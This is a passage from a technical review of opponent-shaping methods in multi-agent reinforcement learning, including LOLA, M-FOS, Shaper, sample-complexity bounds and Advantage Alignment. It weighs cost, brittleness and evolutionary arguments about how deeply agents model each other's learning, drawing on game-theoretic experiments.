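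Better estimators have not made LOLA dependable in larger games. Lu and colleagues left LOLA with DiCE out of their Coin Game tests, citing a 2021 study by Yu and colleagues in which it achieved no significant results in a simplified version of the game, even though the two players shared all rewards.

### M-FOS treats the opponent's learning as one long game

The main reply to the sampling problem is to avoid higher derivatives. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, M-FOS, in which a single move is the choice of a complete strategy. The agent picks a strategy and plays a full game with it, and then the opponent updates its strategy by whatever learning rule it uses. The agent sees the result and picks its next strategy, and this repeats for 100 opponent updates. The agent's score in this larger game, called the meta-game, is its total payoff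 over the sequence.

Shaping then becomes an ordinary learning problem. If an early choice of strategy makes the opponent more cooperative 20 updates later, the total payoff is higher, and a standard learning method makes that choice more likely. The agent needs at most a first derivative of its own score. It doesn't need a formula for how the opponent learns or a derivative of the opponent's update. Lu and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which needs no derivative because it keeps the best of many randomly altered agents.

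In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS got −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which got −2.14. LOLA got −1.30 against a naive learner. LOLA looks only one step ahead, while M-FOS can accept a poor result now to influence how the opponent plays later. Against LOLA, M-FOS got −0.73 and LOLA got −2.09. Two M-FOS agents cooperated and got −1.01 each.

These scores are less informative about samples than they look, because Lu and colleagues calculated the payoff of each pair of strategies exactly in the matrix games. M-FOS did need many opponents that learn. In one of its two training methods, a single batch of experience contained 4,096 sequences of 100 opponent updates, or about 410,000 learning steps by opponents. M-FOS removes the noise of higher derivatives by replaying the opponent's learning many times.

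The Coin Game experiment with M-FOS did use sampled play. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a standard learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two standard learners.

Later work makes this result less convincing. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) found that an agent could do well in the Coin Game by reaching every coin first, which stops a beginner from learning anything. They also found that the current position often reveals what a player did earlier, so an agent without memory can still retaliate. In their tests, an agent without memory scored about as well as the best shaping method.

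### What Shaper added

Khan and colleagues wanted a method that would work from sampled play in longer and larger games. They argue that a shaping agent has to remember both the history of the current game, so that it can reward or punish a recent move, and what they call context, which is how the opponent has changed from game to game. M-FOS uses a separate network for each. Shaper, their simplified version, uses a single network whose memory persists from one game to the next and resets only after the whole sequence of games.

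Shaper was tested on games up to 100 times as long as those in earlier work, and on grid worlds with about 30 times as many states. In a prisoner's dilemma of finite length, where the agents had to learn from samples, Shaper got −0.1 per step against a naive learner that got −2.8. M-FOS got −0.6 and its opponent −2.3. In a grid-world version, where agents collect tokens that determine how they will play, Shaper and its naive partner got 22.4 and 21.5 points per game, while two naive learners got 5.6 each.

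The training method mattered as much as the agent's design. Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS on the grid-world game with reinforcement learning, which follows an estimated gradient, and with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of the network and move towards those that score best. M-FOS scored 7.4 with reinforcement learning and 15.5 with evolution strategies. The researchers conclude that only evolutionary methods work over such long horizons. Each altered copy has to play a full sequence of games against an opponent that starts learning from scratch, so evolution strategies avoid noisy gradients by using a large amount of simulated play.

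Every opponent in this training was a naive learner. Shaper therefore shows that shaping of order 1, or something like it, can scale on simulated samples, but not whether deeper awareness can.

### A bound on the samples that shaping needs

M-FOS avoids noisy derivatives, but its meta-game could be too large to learn. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) give the first theoretical estimate of how many samples shaping needs. They analyse R-FOS, a version of M-FOS that stores everything in tables.

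The state of the meta-game is the pair of strategies that the two agents used last, and strategies vary continuously. Fung and colleagues therefore lay a grid over them and treat all strategies near a grid point as the same. Each agent's strategy is a table with one number for every combination of situation and action. If there are $|S|$ situations, $|A|$ actions and $n$ agents, a state consists of $n|S||A|$ numbers. With grid spacing $d$, the number of grid states $N_s$ and the number of strategies the agent can choose from, $N_a$, satisfy

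$$N_s\le\Big(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{d}+1\Big)^{n|S||A|},\qquad N_a\le\Big(\frac{2\sqrt{|S||A|}}{d}+1\Big)^{|S||A|}$$

The agent then learns with an existing algorithm called R-MAX. It counts how often it has tried each choice in each state. Until it has tried a choice a fixed number of times, it assumes that the choice pays the maximum possible, which drives it to explore. After that it uses the average of what it has seen. Known results for R-MAX imply that, with high probability, the agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one on the grid at all but

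$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{N_s^{2}\,N_a}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{6}}\Big)$$

steps, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step of the meta-game relative to the one before and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. A further error, proportional to the grid spacing, separates the best strategy on the grid from the best one overall. A finer grid reduces this error but requires more samples.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of situations, actions and agents because $n|S||A|$ is in the exponent. In a single round of matching pennies, each player has one situation and two actions, so a state consists of four numbers. With an illustrative spacing of 0.1, the grid has up to 2.8 million states and the full table has up to 2.4 billion entries. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, a state consists of 20 numbers, and the same spacing gives about $10^{39}$ states.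 Fung and colleagues could not run this version even for matching pennies, because the table did not fit in memory.

In another version of the analysis, the agent remembers past play instead of the strategies themselves. If $h$ is the number of remembered steps, there are $(|S||A|)^{nh}$ possible histories. In matching pennies this is $4^h$, and the bound contains the square of that number, $16^h$. Each extra step of memory should therefore take up to 16 times as many samples.

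### The matching-pennies test

To test this prediction, Fung and colleagues simplified the second version further. The agent remembered only the last $h$ actions, and it chose between heads and tails instead of choosing a complete strategy table. When they trained it with $h$ equal to 2, 3 and 4, learning levelled off at about 4,096 ($16^3$), 65,536 ($16^4$) and 1,048,576 ($16^5$) games. Adding one to $h$ multiplied the number of games by 16, as the theory predicts.

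The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on two ratios, each from averages over three training runs. Fung and colleagues give the points where learning levelled off only as approximate whole powers of 16, so a true factor of 10 or 20 would have looked much the same. The right prediction for the simplified agent may also not be 16. They describe its state as having size $2^h$. If that means $2^h$ possible histories, the same reasoning gives a factor of 4 per step, and the theory no longer explains the observed 16.

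The theorem gives a number of samples that is enough for one algorithm, so it does not show that shaping always takes exponentially many. Other algorithms may need far fewer. An algorithm that uses a table learns about each state separately, while a neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. M-FOS and Shaper learned to shape opponents in games where no such table could exist. The proof also assumes that small changes in strategy have small effects, which may not hold for an opponent that switches abruptly from one action to another.

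The result also doesn't measure the effect of raising the order of learning awareness. R-FOS shapes a naive learner throughout, and Fung and colleagues leave the case of two agents shaping each other to future work. The test varies how far back the agent remembers, so the factor of 16 applies to lengthening its memory. The factor for moving from order 1 to order 2 could be higher or lower.

### Shaping without a second derivative

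Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, keeps the gradient approach but removes the higher derivatives. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, report that LOLA and M-FOS scale poorly beyond simple games. In Advantage Alignment, each agent learns by an ordinary first-order method, but replaces its own advantage $A^i$ with

$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t$$

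The inner sum measures how much better or worse things have gone for agent $i$ so far than it expected, and $A^j_t$ measures how good the current move is for agent $j$. Moves that help agent $j$ become more attractive if the past has gone well for agent $i$, and moves that hurt agent $j$ become more attractive if it has gone badly. $\beta$ sets the strength of this effect.

Suppose agent $i$ cooperates half the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs. Cooperating then has an advantage of −0.5 for agent $i$ and +1 for agent $j$. Let $\beta\gamma$ be 0.5. If the inner sum is +2, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and agent $i$ learns to cooperate. If the inner sum is −2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) × 1 = −1.5, and agent $i$ learns to defect. The outcome resembles tit-for-tat. The agent estimates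 only advantages, which many learning methods estimate anyway.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years of climate risk. They first made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise the agents' private and common interests hardly conflicted. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then reached higher total wealth than all the others compared, including agents with built-in rewards for climate-friendly investment.

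This is evidence that shaping can work in a fairly complicated environment without second derivatives, though it does not measure how many samples the method saves. The method also needs an estimate of every other agent's advantage, which requires some knowledge of the others' payoffs. That knowledge is easy to get when one developer trains all the agents in a simulation, but harder when the other agents belong to someone else. The formula also has no higher-order version. If methods like this one are good enough, the noise of third derivatives matters less, because agents have less reason to estimate them.

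### Simulated games and real encounters

The disagreement with the cost view depends largely on where the samples come from. If a developer can run both the environment and the opponent, cheaper computation buys more samples. In the invented example above, going from LOLA to order 2 took about 50 times as many games, so a fiftyfold fall in the price of simulation, or about 1.7 successive tenfold cuts, would offset the increase. The sampling limit then works like the computation costs in the cost view, because each further order multiplies the cost.

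Training in simulation can also reduce the number of real encounters an agent needs later. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper, then fixed its parameters and tested it against newly initialised opponents it had not met. It adjusted to them using only its memory. This works as long as the real opponent learns in much the same way as the simulated ones. Errors in the model of the opponent are a separate problem.

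Cheap computation helps much less when the data come only from real encounters. Foerster and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a natural setting for learning like LOLA's, with a company periodically retraining its cars on data from the whole fleet. Better computers let the company analyse its data faster, but the cars still have to collect those data by driving.

The difference is larger for M-FOS, because each of its steps is a learning step by its opponent. If a real opponent updated its strategy once a week, the 410,000 opponent updates in one of Lu and colleagues' training batches would take nearly 8,000 years. Practising on 4,096 similar opponents at once would shorten that to about two years, but training takes many batches.

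Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could one day shape trading models, recommendation systems and other systems trained on real-world data. An outsider usually has no copy of such a system and cannot reset it to see how it would have learned if treated differently. The owner decides when to retrain it, so however cheap computation becomes, the outsider sees only as many updates as the owner makes.

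## The view that deep models of opponents are too brittle

An agent with unlimited samples could still have the wrong model of its opponent. On this view, each level of the model depends on a guess about the level below, and the errors accumulate until a deep model is less reliable than a crude one.

### How errors build up

In this invented example, a chain of reasoning is right only if every step is right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The first two rows of the table use error rates of 0.19 and 0.06 from the experiments described below.

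| Chance that each step is right | Three-step chain is right | Five-step chain is right | Longest chain that is right at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 53% | 35% | 3 steps |
| 0.94 | 83% | 73% | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 68 steps |

The last column is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the depth. Depth changes much less in the cost example, where a tenfold price cut added between one and three levels. Errors can matter less in real reasoning, because a mistake at one step doesn't always change the final choice. The example also leaves out how other players' mistakes change which choices are best.

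### Errors in the centipede game

In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) let different types of reasoner compete in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing either to take 80% of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles the pot. The pot starts at 0.5. With six decisions, the payoffs are as follows.

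| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at the 1st decision | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player 2 takes at the 2nd | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Player 1 takes at the 3rd | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Player 2 takes at the 4th | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Player 1 takes at the 5th | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Player 2 takes at the 6th | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Nobody takes | 25.6 | 6.4 |

At the last decision, Player 2 does better by taking than by passing. Player 1, expecting this, does better by taking one decision earlier. If both players keep reasoning backwards, Player 1 takes at once and gets 0.4, but people rarely play this way.

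Two of the five types make no mistakes. One takes at the first opportunity, as full backward reasoning recommends. The other, level 0, aims for its own highest payoff without reasoning about the opponent, so it never takes as Player 1 and takes at the sixth decision as Player 2. The remaining three types reason one to five levels up from level 0, but at each level they depart from the best reply with probability $\varepsilon$, and the next level builds on the mistake. The unbiased type errs in either direction, the positively biased type only towards stopping later, and the negatively biased type only towards stopping earlier.

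In a population of 100, players tend to copy others who earn more, and a parameter called selection strength sets how reliably they do so. Reasoning does not reduce a player's earnings. Saponara and colleagues fitted $\varepsilon$ and the selection strength to people's choices in two earlier experiments. The best-fitting value of $\varepsilon$ was 0.186 for the experiment in Japan and 0.062 for the one in the United States.

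With the higher error rate and strong selection, positively biased level-1 players take over the whole population. With the lower rate and strong selection, level 2 makes up 60 to 68% of the population, levels 1 and 3 are about equally common, and levels 4 and 5 disappear. Saponara and colleagues explain that each extra step passes on and amplifies earlier mistakes, which implicitly penalizes depth.

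The payoffs suggest a more specific reason. Level 2 plays differently from level 1 only as Player 2. It takes at the fourth decision, for a payoff of 3.2, because it expects Player 1 to take at the fifth. But a positively biased level-1 opponent passes at the fifth by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. If Player 2 waits for the sixth decision, it gets 12.8 after such a mistake and 1.6 otherwise, an average of $1.6+11.2\,\varepsilon$. This is more than 3.2 whenever $\varepsilon$ is above 1/7, or about 0.14. One of the two fitted error rates is below that threshold, and the other, 0.186, is above it. At 0.186, Player 2 would earn more on average by waiting, even though taking at the fourth decision is the best reply to a level-1 player that makes no mistakes.

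The type that takes at once never spreads either. Among positively biased level-1 players with the higher error rate, it would average 0.6 per game, while they average about 5.0 with each other. Its own reasoning contains no errors, but it fails because it plays as if everyone else reasoned perfectly too. An agent with unlimited computation could make the same mistake. Errors can also raise payoffs. Two positively biased level-1 players earn about 5.0 together at the higher error rate and 4.3 at the lower one, because their mistakes keep the game going.

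### How far the centipede results reach

Saponara and colleagues built on a simpler model from the same group, described in *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024). Its players all reason the same way but differ in depth and in their initial belief about when others would take. A mistake shifts the inferred stopping point one step earlier or later, and the next level of reasoning starts from the shifted point. The fitted error rate was about 0.19. Level 2 was the most common and levels above 3 were the rarest, again without any penalty for deeper reasoning.

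That result depended on the reasoning procedure and the game. When Lenaerts and colleagues tried two other reasoning procedures, the populations that best fit human play mostly used levels 0 and 1. In a version of the game where the pot doesn't grow, the best-fitting population consisted mostly of players who take early without reasoning at all. Lenaerts and colleagues got an error rate of 0.19 from a four-decision game, while Saponara and colleagues got 0.062 from a six-decision game in the same American study. The error rate therefore seems to depend on the model and the game as well as on the people, which makes it a poor guide to how accurately an AI agent would reason.

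Level 1 also takes over only when selection strength is at least 0.4, whereas the values that best fit human behaviour were 0.063 and 0.032. At those fitted values, positively biased level-1 players made up about 51% of the population for the Japanese data and about 18% for the American data. Both models assume that every player believes others reason one level less deeply and never updates that belief, and neither includes an agent that learns from its opponent. The models support the claim that errors can limit depth when thinking carries no penalty, but they do not show where the limit lies for learning agents.

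### Inferring how an opponent will learn

A learning agent faces this problem even at the first order. LOLA's formula contains the opponent's parameters, which an opponent with competing interests has no reason to reveal. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested agents that estimate these parameters by finding the values that make the opponent's observed moves most likely. The agents keep refitting their estimates to recent play because the opponent is changing. In the Coin Game, having to estimate the parameters reduced the share of coins agents picked up that were their own colour from about 80% to about 60%. Agents that ignored colour would score 50%, so about two thirds of the benefit was lost.

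More data on the opponent's moves cannot fully solve this, because many settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same behaviour. Foerster and colleagues give the example of reordering the units in a layer. The networks in their Coin Game had 32 hidden units, which can be ordered in about $2.6\times10^{35}$ ways. Reordering alone is harmless, since the reordered network learns in the same way.

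Other kinds of redundancy do affect learning. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so its behaviour depends only on the product $ab$. An opponent with weights 1 and 1 currently behaves identically to one with weights 2 and ½. But a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first opponent and 4.25 for the second, so the second learns more than twice as fast. An agent could therefore predict every current move correctly and still misjudge the opponent's next learning step, which LOLA needs to predict.

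When both agents work from estimates, an order-2 agent facing a LOLA opponent also has to guess what the opponent believes about the order-2 agent's parameters, and it never observes those beliefs. Foerster and colleagues' test of order 2 did not require this second guess, because each agent knew the other's exact parameters.

### Opponents the agent has not met before

If opponent models are brittle, agents should do worse against unfamiliar opponents than against those they trained with. Recent tests have had mixed results, and none compared different orders of learning awareness.

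*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) compares a standard agent on a partly hidden map with one that also uses a heatmap of its inferences about the opponent. The heatmap agent's advantage carried over to foraging opponents it had never met, but in the well-trained cases that advantage disappeared against an opponent that tracks. The agent had also come to rely on the heatmap. In thick fog against an unfamiliar forager, taking the heatmap away turned its advantage of 0.31 goals over the standard agent into a deficit of 0.37.

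Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models in repeated hide-and-seek. Two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scores are the reverse. Several opponents were programs with a known depth of recursive reasoning. They were based on a design in *Theory of Mind* by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), which asked whether the limits of human recursive reasoning might be adaptive. The level-0 program learns how often the other player picks each action, and each higher-level program models the other player as a learner of a lower level.

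Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on games against six kinds of opponent. Against one of the six, the level-2 program, the untrained model averaged −13.5 points over 50 rounds when it was the seeker and −14.4 when it was the hider. After training, its averages in the two roles were +2.3 and −1.2. The trained model then played GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that was not among the six. Its training transferred when it played as seeker (+1.9) but apparently not when it played as hider (−14.7).

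What language-model agents learn sometimes transfers much better to new opponents. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a small model learned to keep its user's private information from a counterpart. Training reduced leaks by 43 percentage points against the counterpart used in training and by 38 points against an unfamiliar model from a different company. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), language models wrote strategies for an adversarial game and improved them by playing five opponents. Some methods produced strategies that did nearly as well against five new opponents, while others overfitted to the original five.

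Shaping agents can also cope with new opponents if they learn a form of reciprocity. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train language models on games including one about dividing items. Against an opponent that always claimed everything, their agents averaged 82.0 points to the opponent's 86.5, while unconditional cooperators averaged 68.3 to its 141.7. In a second game, about dividing coins after an exchange of messages, the researchers froze the trained agent and trained a new agent to maximise its reward against it. The new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without Advantage Alignment training, learned to exploit it. A reciprocating agent only needs to notice how the other side is treating it, so it has less to get wrong than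 an agent that predicts the other side's learning. The training does not always work, since two of eight runs ended in greedy play.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, shapers exploited opponents that began with very different tendencies to cooperate. But each shaper was trained specifically for its opponent, so the paper did not test whether a shaper could handle an unfamiliar one.

### Whether cheaper computation reduces the errors

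One reply is that better models make fewer mistakes per step, and judging by the first table, even modest gains in accuracy would allow much deeper reasoning. Cheaper computation could bring such gains. For example, an agent could work out each step five times and go with the majority. If the mistakes are independent, a step that is right 81% of the time becomes right about 95% of the time. The chance of getting every step right in a five-step chain then rises from 35% to 77%, for five times the computation.

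Repetition does not correct a mistake that every attempt shares, such as a wrong model of the opponent's learning rule. If half of the 19% error rate comes from such mistakes, each step will be wrong at least 9.5% of the time however often the agent repeats it, and the five-step chain will be right at most 61% of the time.

Xie and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 suggest that the shared kind matters more. When they gave the model an opponent's exact update rules and had it carry its own calculations forward from round to round, it reproduced the opponent's action probabilities to within 0.001 in 96.3% of 54 decisions. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the history of play, and its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Supplying the correct beliefs raised the share of decisions on which it chose the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. These are small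 samples from one simple game, but the model was much better at calculating with a correct description of its opponent than at finding one.

More thinking did not reliably improve play. As hider against the level-2 program, the open model GPT-OSS-20B made the winning choice in 48.4%, 47.0% and 47.7% of rounds at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The largest Qwen2.5 model did worse than a much smaller one in both roles. The one clear gain in GPT-5.4's own play was as hider, where its score rose by 9.0 points per match when it had to write down a prediction of the opponent's move before acting. As seeker, its score rose by 1.7, which could be chance.

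Deeper opponents are harder to model partly because the agent has more to infer about them. In Xie and colleagues' programs, the complete state of an opponent has 2 numbers at level 0, 13 at level 1, and 37 at level 2. The agent has to infer these numbers from a few dozen choices between two actions, and several different states may fit the same history. Longer inference can extract more information from that history, but the agent still has only those few dozen rounds to learn from.

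Training can supply knowledge that the history lacks. Xie and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to predict opponents' moves and withheld the description of the opponent in half of the examples. On new histories without a description, its prediction error was about 32% lower than after the same amount of training with the description always included. Predictions improved for level-1 and level-2 opponents but got worse for level 0.

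Cheaper computation would allow more training of this kind and a wider range of simulated opponents. In Piche and colleagues' item-dividing game, agents that trained only against their current selves ended up playing greedily, while agents that also faced earlier versions of themselves mostly learned to cooperate. In their other two games, the earlier versions made little difference. But a developer with no information about somebody else's agent cannot use more simulations to find out whether the simulated opponents learn as that agent does.

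## The view that extra depth stops paying even when thinking is free

Agents may also stay shallow because going deeper would gain them nothing more. If so, they would remain at low orders of learning awareness even with free computation, unlimited data and correct models of their opponents. Foerster and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked whether LOLA would set off an arms race.

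### LOLA against an order-2 agent

Foerster and colleagues paired naive learners and LOLA agents with each other and with order-2 agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The agents had one round of memory, exact gradients and a step size of 0.5, and each knew the other's parameters. Scores included no penalty for the extra computation that order 2 requires. The table gives the row agent's average payoff per round.

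| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Order 2 | −1.46 | −1.17 | no result |

When a LOLA agent replaces one of two naive learners, both players do better. Two LOLA agents come close to full cooperation, but if one of them moves up to order 2, both do worse. Against a naive learner, the order-2 agent gets 0.18 less than a LOLA agent would.

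A wrong model of the opponent can explain only part of this. The order-2 agent assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, which is false of the naive learner but exactly true of the LOLA agent. When the order-2 agent played the LOLA agent, the LOLA agent had the wrong model, because it assumed its opponent was a naive learner. The order-2 agent still earned no more than the LOLA agent.

Foerster and colleagues do not explain the result. One possible reason is that both rules look only one learning step ahead, so an agent can predict its opponent's next step perfectly and still steer the opponent toward behavior that lowers the agent's own score later. There was also little room for improvement, since two players in this game average at most −1 per round and two LOLA agents already get −1.04. An agent can get more than −1 only if its partner gets less, and a partner that has settled on tit-for-tat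 prevents that, since the best reply to tit-for-tat here is to cooperate throughout.

### Who can invade whom

These payoffs are enough to calculate each newcomer's invasion fitness, which the last column gives.

| Established type | Newcomer | Newcomer earns | Established agents earn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | LOLA | −1.28 | −1.99 | +0.71 |
| Naive learner | Order 2 | −1.46 | −1.99 | +0.53 |
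| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.54 | −1.04 | −0.50 |
| LOLA | Order 2 | −1.17 | −1.04 | −0.13 |

LOLA would be kept out of a population of naive learners only if more than 0.71 per round were deducted for its computation, which is a very large deduction given that the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection differ by only 1. An order-2 agent among LOLA agents is 0.13 behind even with no deduction, so making computation free would not let it in.

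An order-2 agent could spread among naive learners, but LOLA would spread faster. If a share $p$ of the population uses LOLA and the rest are naive, a LOLA agent earns $-1.28+0.24p$ and an order-2 newcomer earns $-1.46+0.29p$. LOLA therefore leads by $0.18-0.05p$, which is at least 0.13 in any mix.

If the newcomer could recognise its opponent and use whichever of the three learning rules gets the highest payoff against it, it would use LOLA against both naive learners (−1.28) and LOLA agents (−1.04). It would then get the same payoffs as an agent that always uses LOLA, so the ability to go deeper would neither help nor hurt it. Even a slight disadvantage that came with the ability would be enough to select against it.

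### What the test leaves open

The result comes from one game, one length of memory and one step size. Foerster and colleagues do not report how much these payoffs varied. If they varied as much as the payoffs of LOLA pairs did in the main experiment, and came from as many runs, the deficit of 0.13 is more than three standard errors and probably real. The gap of 0.03 between the order-2 agent and its LOLA partner could easily be due to chance.

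A LOLA newcomer in an order-2 population gets −1.14, so it can invade only if order-2 agents get less than that with each other. Foerster and colleagues did not test that pairing. If order-2 agents get more than −1.14 with each other, neither type can invade the other, and whichever is established first stays.

Willi and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. They paired identical higher-order agents in the same game at two look-ahead rates. The look-ahead rate is the size of the learning step that an agent assumes its opponent will take. At 0.03 the agents learned to defect, as did every other method in the comparison. At 1.0 their updates diverged and they scored badly. Two defectors get about −2 each, so LOLA would easily invade them if it still earned −1.14 against them. But Foerster and colleagues used a rate of 0.5, and payoffs from separate experiments may not be comparable.

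LOLA can still be beaten, even though order 2 brought no gain. Foerster and colleagues expected that some method could exploit LOLA as LOLA exploits naive learners, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning strategies, and they suggested trying global search. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS later exploited LOLA without using a higher order.

Even order 1 helps more in some games than in others. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament with four established learning algorithms. LOLA earned the highest average payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

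### When each agent expects the other to give way

A higher order of learning awareness can do worse than none, as in the Tandem game. Agent 1 chooses a number $x$ and agent 2 chooses $y$. Their payoffs are $2x-(x+y)^2$ and $2y-(x+y)^2$ respectively, so each wants its own number to be high and the total to be low. Naive learners stop moving when $x+y=1$.

Willi and colleagues prove that, with a look-ahead rate of 1, an agent of order $n$ changes its number by

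$$h^n=2^{\,n+2}-2(1+x+y)$$

The table applies this formula to two agents that start at one half each, where naive learners would stay.

| Order of both agents | Each agent's step | Each agent's new number | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | −72 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.5 | −600 |
| 3 | 28 | 28.5 | −3,192 |

A LOLA agent calculates that for every unit it adds to its own number, the other agent will subtract two from its own. Adding therefore seems to lower the total, so it adds. The other agent reasons the same way, and neither lowers its number. An order-2 agent expects the other to raise its number, as a LOLA agent does, but still to subtract two units for each unit the order-2 agent adds. It therefore adds even more.

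Smaller steps avoid the explosion, but they also make extra orders nearly redundant. Each further order adds a correction that contains one more factor of the look-ahead rate, so the corrections shrink quickly when the rate is low. Willi and colleagues measure how far each agent's update is from the right one, given what the other agent actually does. In the Tandem game, at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, this mismatch falls from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at order 6. At a rate of 1, it rises from 128 to 131,072. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 0.03, the updates at orders 1, 2 and 4 were equally similar in direction to those of COLA, Willi and colleagues' own method.

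COLA trains a neural network to find updates that are correct for both agents at once, which is what infinite depth would provide if the sequence of orders converged. Willi and colleagues prove that mutually correct updates can still push agents away from the resting points of the Tandem game, behaviour they describe as arrogant. Wrong models are therefore not the whole problem, since an agent can correctly predict how the other will respond and still try to make it give way.

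COLA did have advantages at high look-ahead rates. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with close to the best possible total payoff, while the higher-order agents diverged. So accurate mutual modelling can help when agents take large steps, but adding orders one at a time did not make the modelling accurate.

### Models of reasoning with no cost of thinking

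Evolutionary models have examined many more games than the experiments with LOLA, but most of them concern depth of reasoning rather than learning awareness. Stahl, Mohlin, and Devaine and colleagues each let types that reason to different depths compete. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated contests between agents up to level 4. The table compares the results of these models when thinking carries no penalty.

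| Model | Game | Result without a cost | Needs a cost to stop escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl | Any fixed two-player game, if play settles down | Players who never reason survive alongside smart ones | No |
| Mohlin | Coordination games | All levels above 0 earn the same | No |
| Mohlin | Hawk-dove games | Different levels coexist | No |
| Mohlin | "Machiavellian" games | The highest levels take over | Yes |
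| Devaine and colleagues | Battle of the sexes | One third level 1, two thirds level 2 | No |
| Devaine and colleagues | Hide-and-seek | Level 4, the highest included, takes over | Yes, within the levels tested |
| de Weerd and colleagues | Rock-paper-scissors and a five-action version | Levels 1 and 2 win clearly, level 3 narrowly, level 4 no longer | No |

Stahl's model includes "dumb" players, who always choose the same action, and smart players of increasing level, who know how common the lower types are and predict what they will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a dumb player who always defects acts like every smart player and earns the same, so dumb defectors never die out, though dumb cooperators do. Stahl concludes that "being right is just as good as being smart". He proves that whenever the population's play settles down, every level present at the start survives.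 If there is no highest level and play never settles, he cannot rule out that ever smarter types take over. Subtracting an amount from players' payoffs that grows with their level puts an upper limit on the levels that survive, but the dumb players survive even without this.

Mohlin shows that the value of depth depends on the game. In a coordination game, where each action is the best reply to itself, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to random play. Players at every higher level choose the same action, so thinking beyond level 1 makes no difference.

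In a hawk-dove game, it is best to fight an opponent who yields and yield to one who fights. Suppose two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk facing a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0. Level 1 plays hawk, which does better against random play. Level 2 replies to level 1 with dove, level 3 replies to level 2 with hawk, and higher levels keep alternating. Level 3 therefore has no advantage over level 1. When two thirds of the population play hawk, hawks and doves both earn ⅔, so no level does better than another. If a level becomes too common, it earns less than the levels that play the other move. Mohlin (2012) finds that lower and higher types also coexist when players reply to the average of past play.

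Extra depth keeps giving an advantage in the games that Mohlin calls Machiavellian, whose actions run from naive to cunning. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, if everyone names 290 and the transfer is 5, a newcomer who names 289 gets 294, which is 4 more than the others get with each other. Once everyone names 289, naming 288 brings the same gain. The descent would therefore stop if each further step of reasoning cost more than 4, but not if it cost less. The population also earns less after each step. In Mohlin's model, such games lead everyone to one of the highest levels, although this can fail if higher types can recognise lower ones.

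### Competition and coordination between learners

Devaine and colleagues had players of levels 0 to 4 play each other in all 25 combinations, with 512 rounds per game and 500 repetitions of each pairing. They then used the average payoffs in replicator dynamics. Xie and colleagues based their programs on these players. Players at level 2 and above also have to infer which lower level their opponent is using.

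In hide-and-seek, the deeper player wins on average, but its winnings shrink as the gap in levels widens. Devaine and colleagues call this an "informational cost". A deeper player must infer more unknown quantities from the same moves, so its predictions are less precise. This slows the shift toward deeper players, but level 0 still dies out first, then level 1, and so on until only level 4 is left. The model includes no deeper levels, so it cannot show whether the loss of precision would eventually stop the shift.

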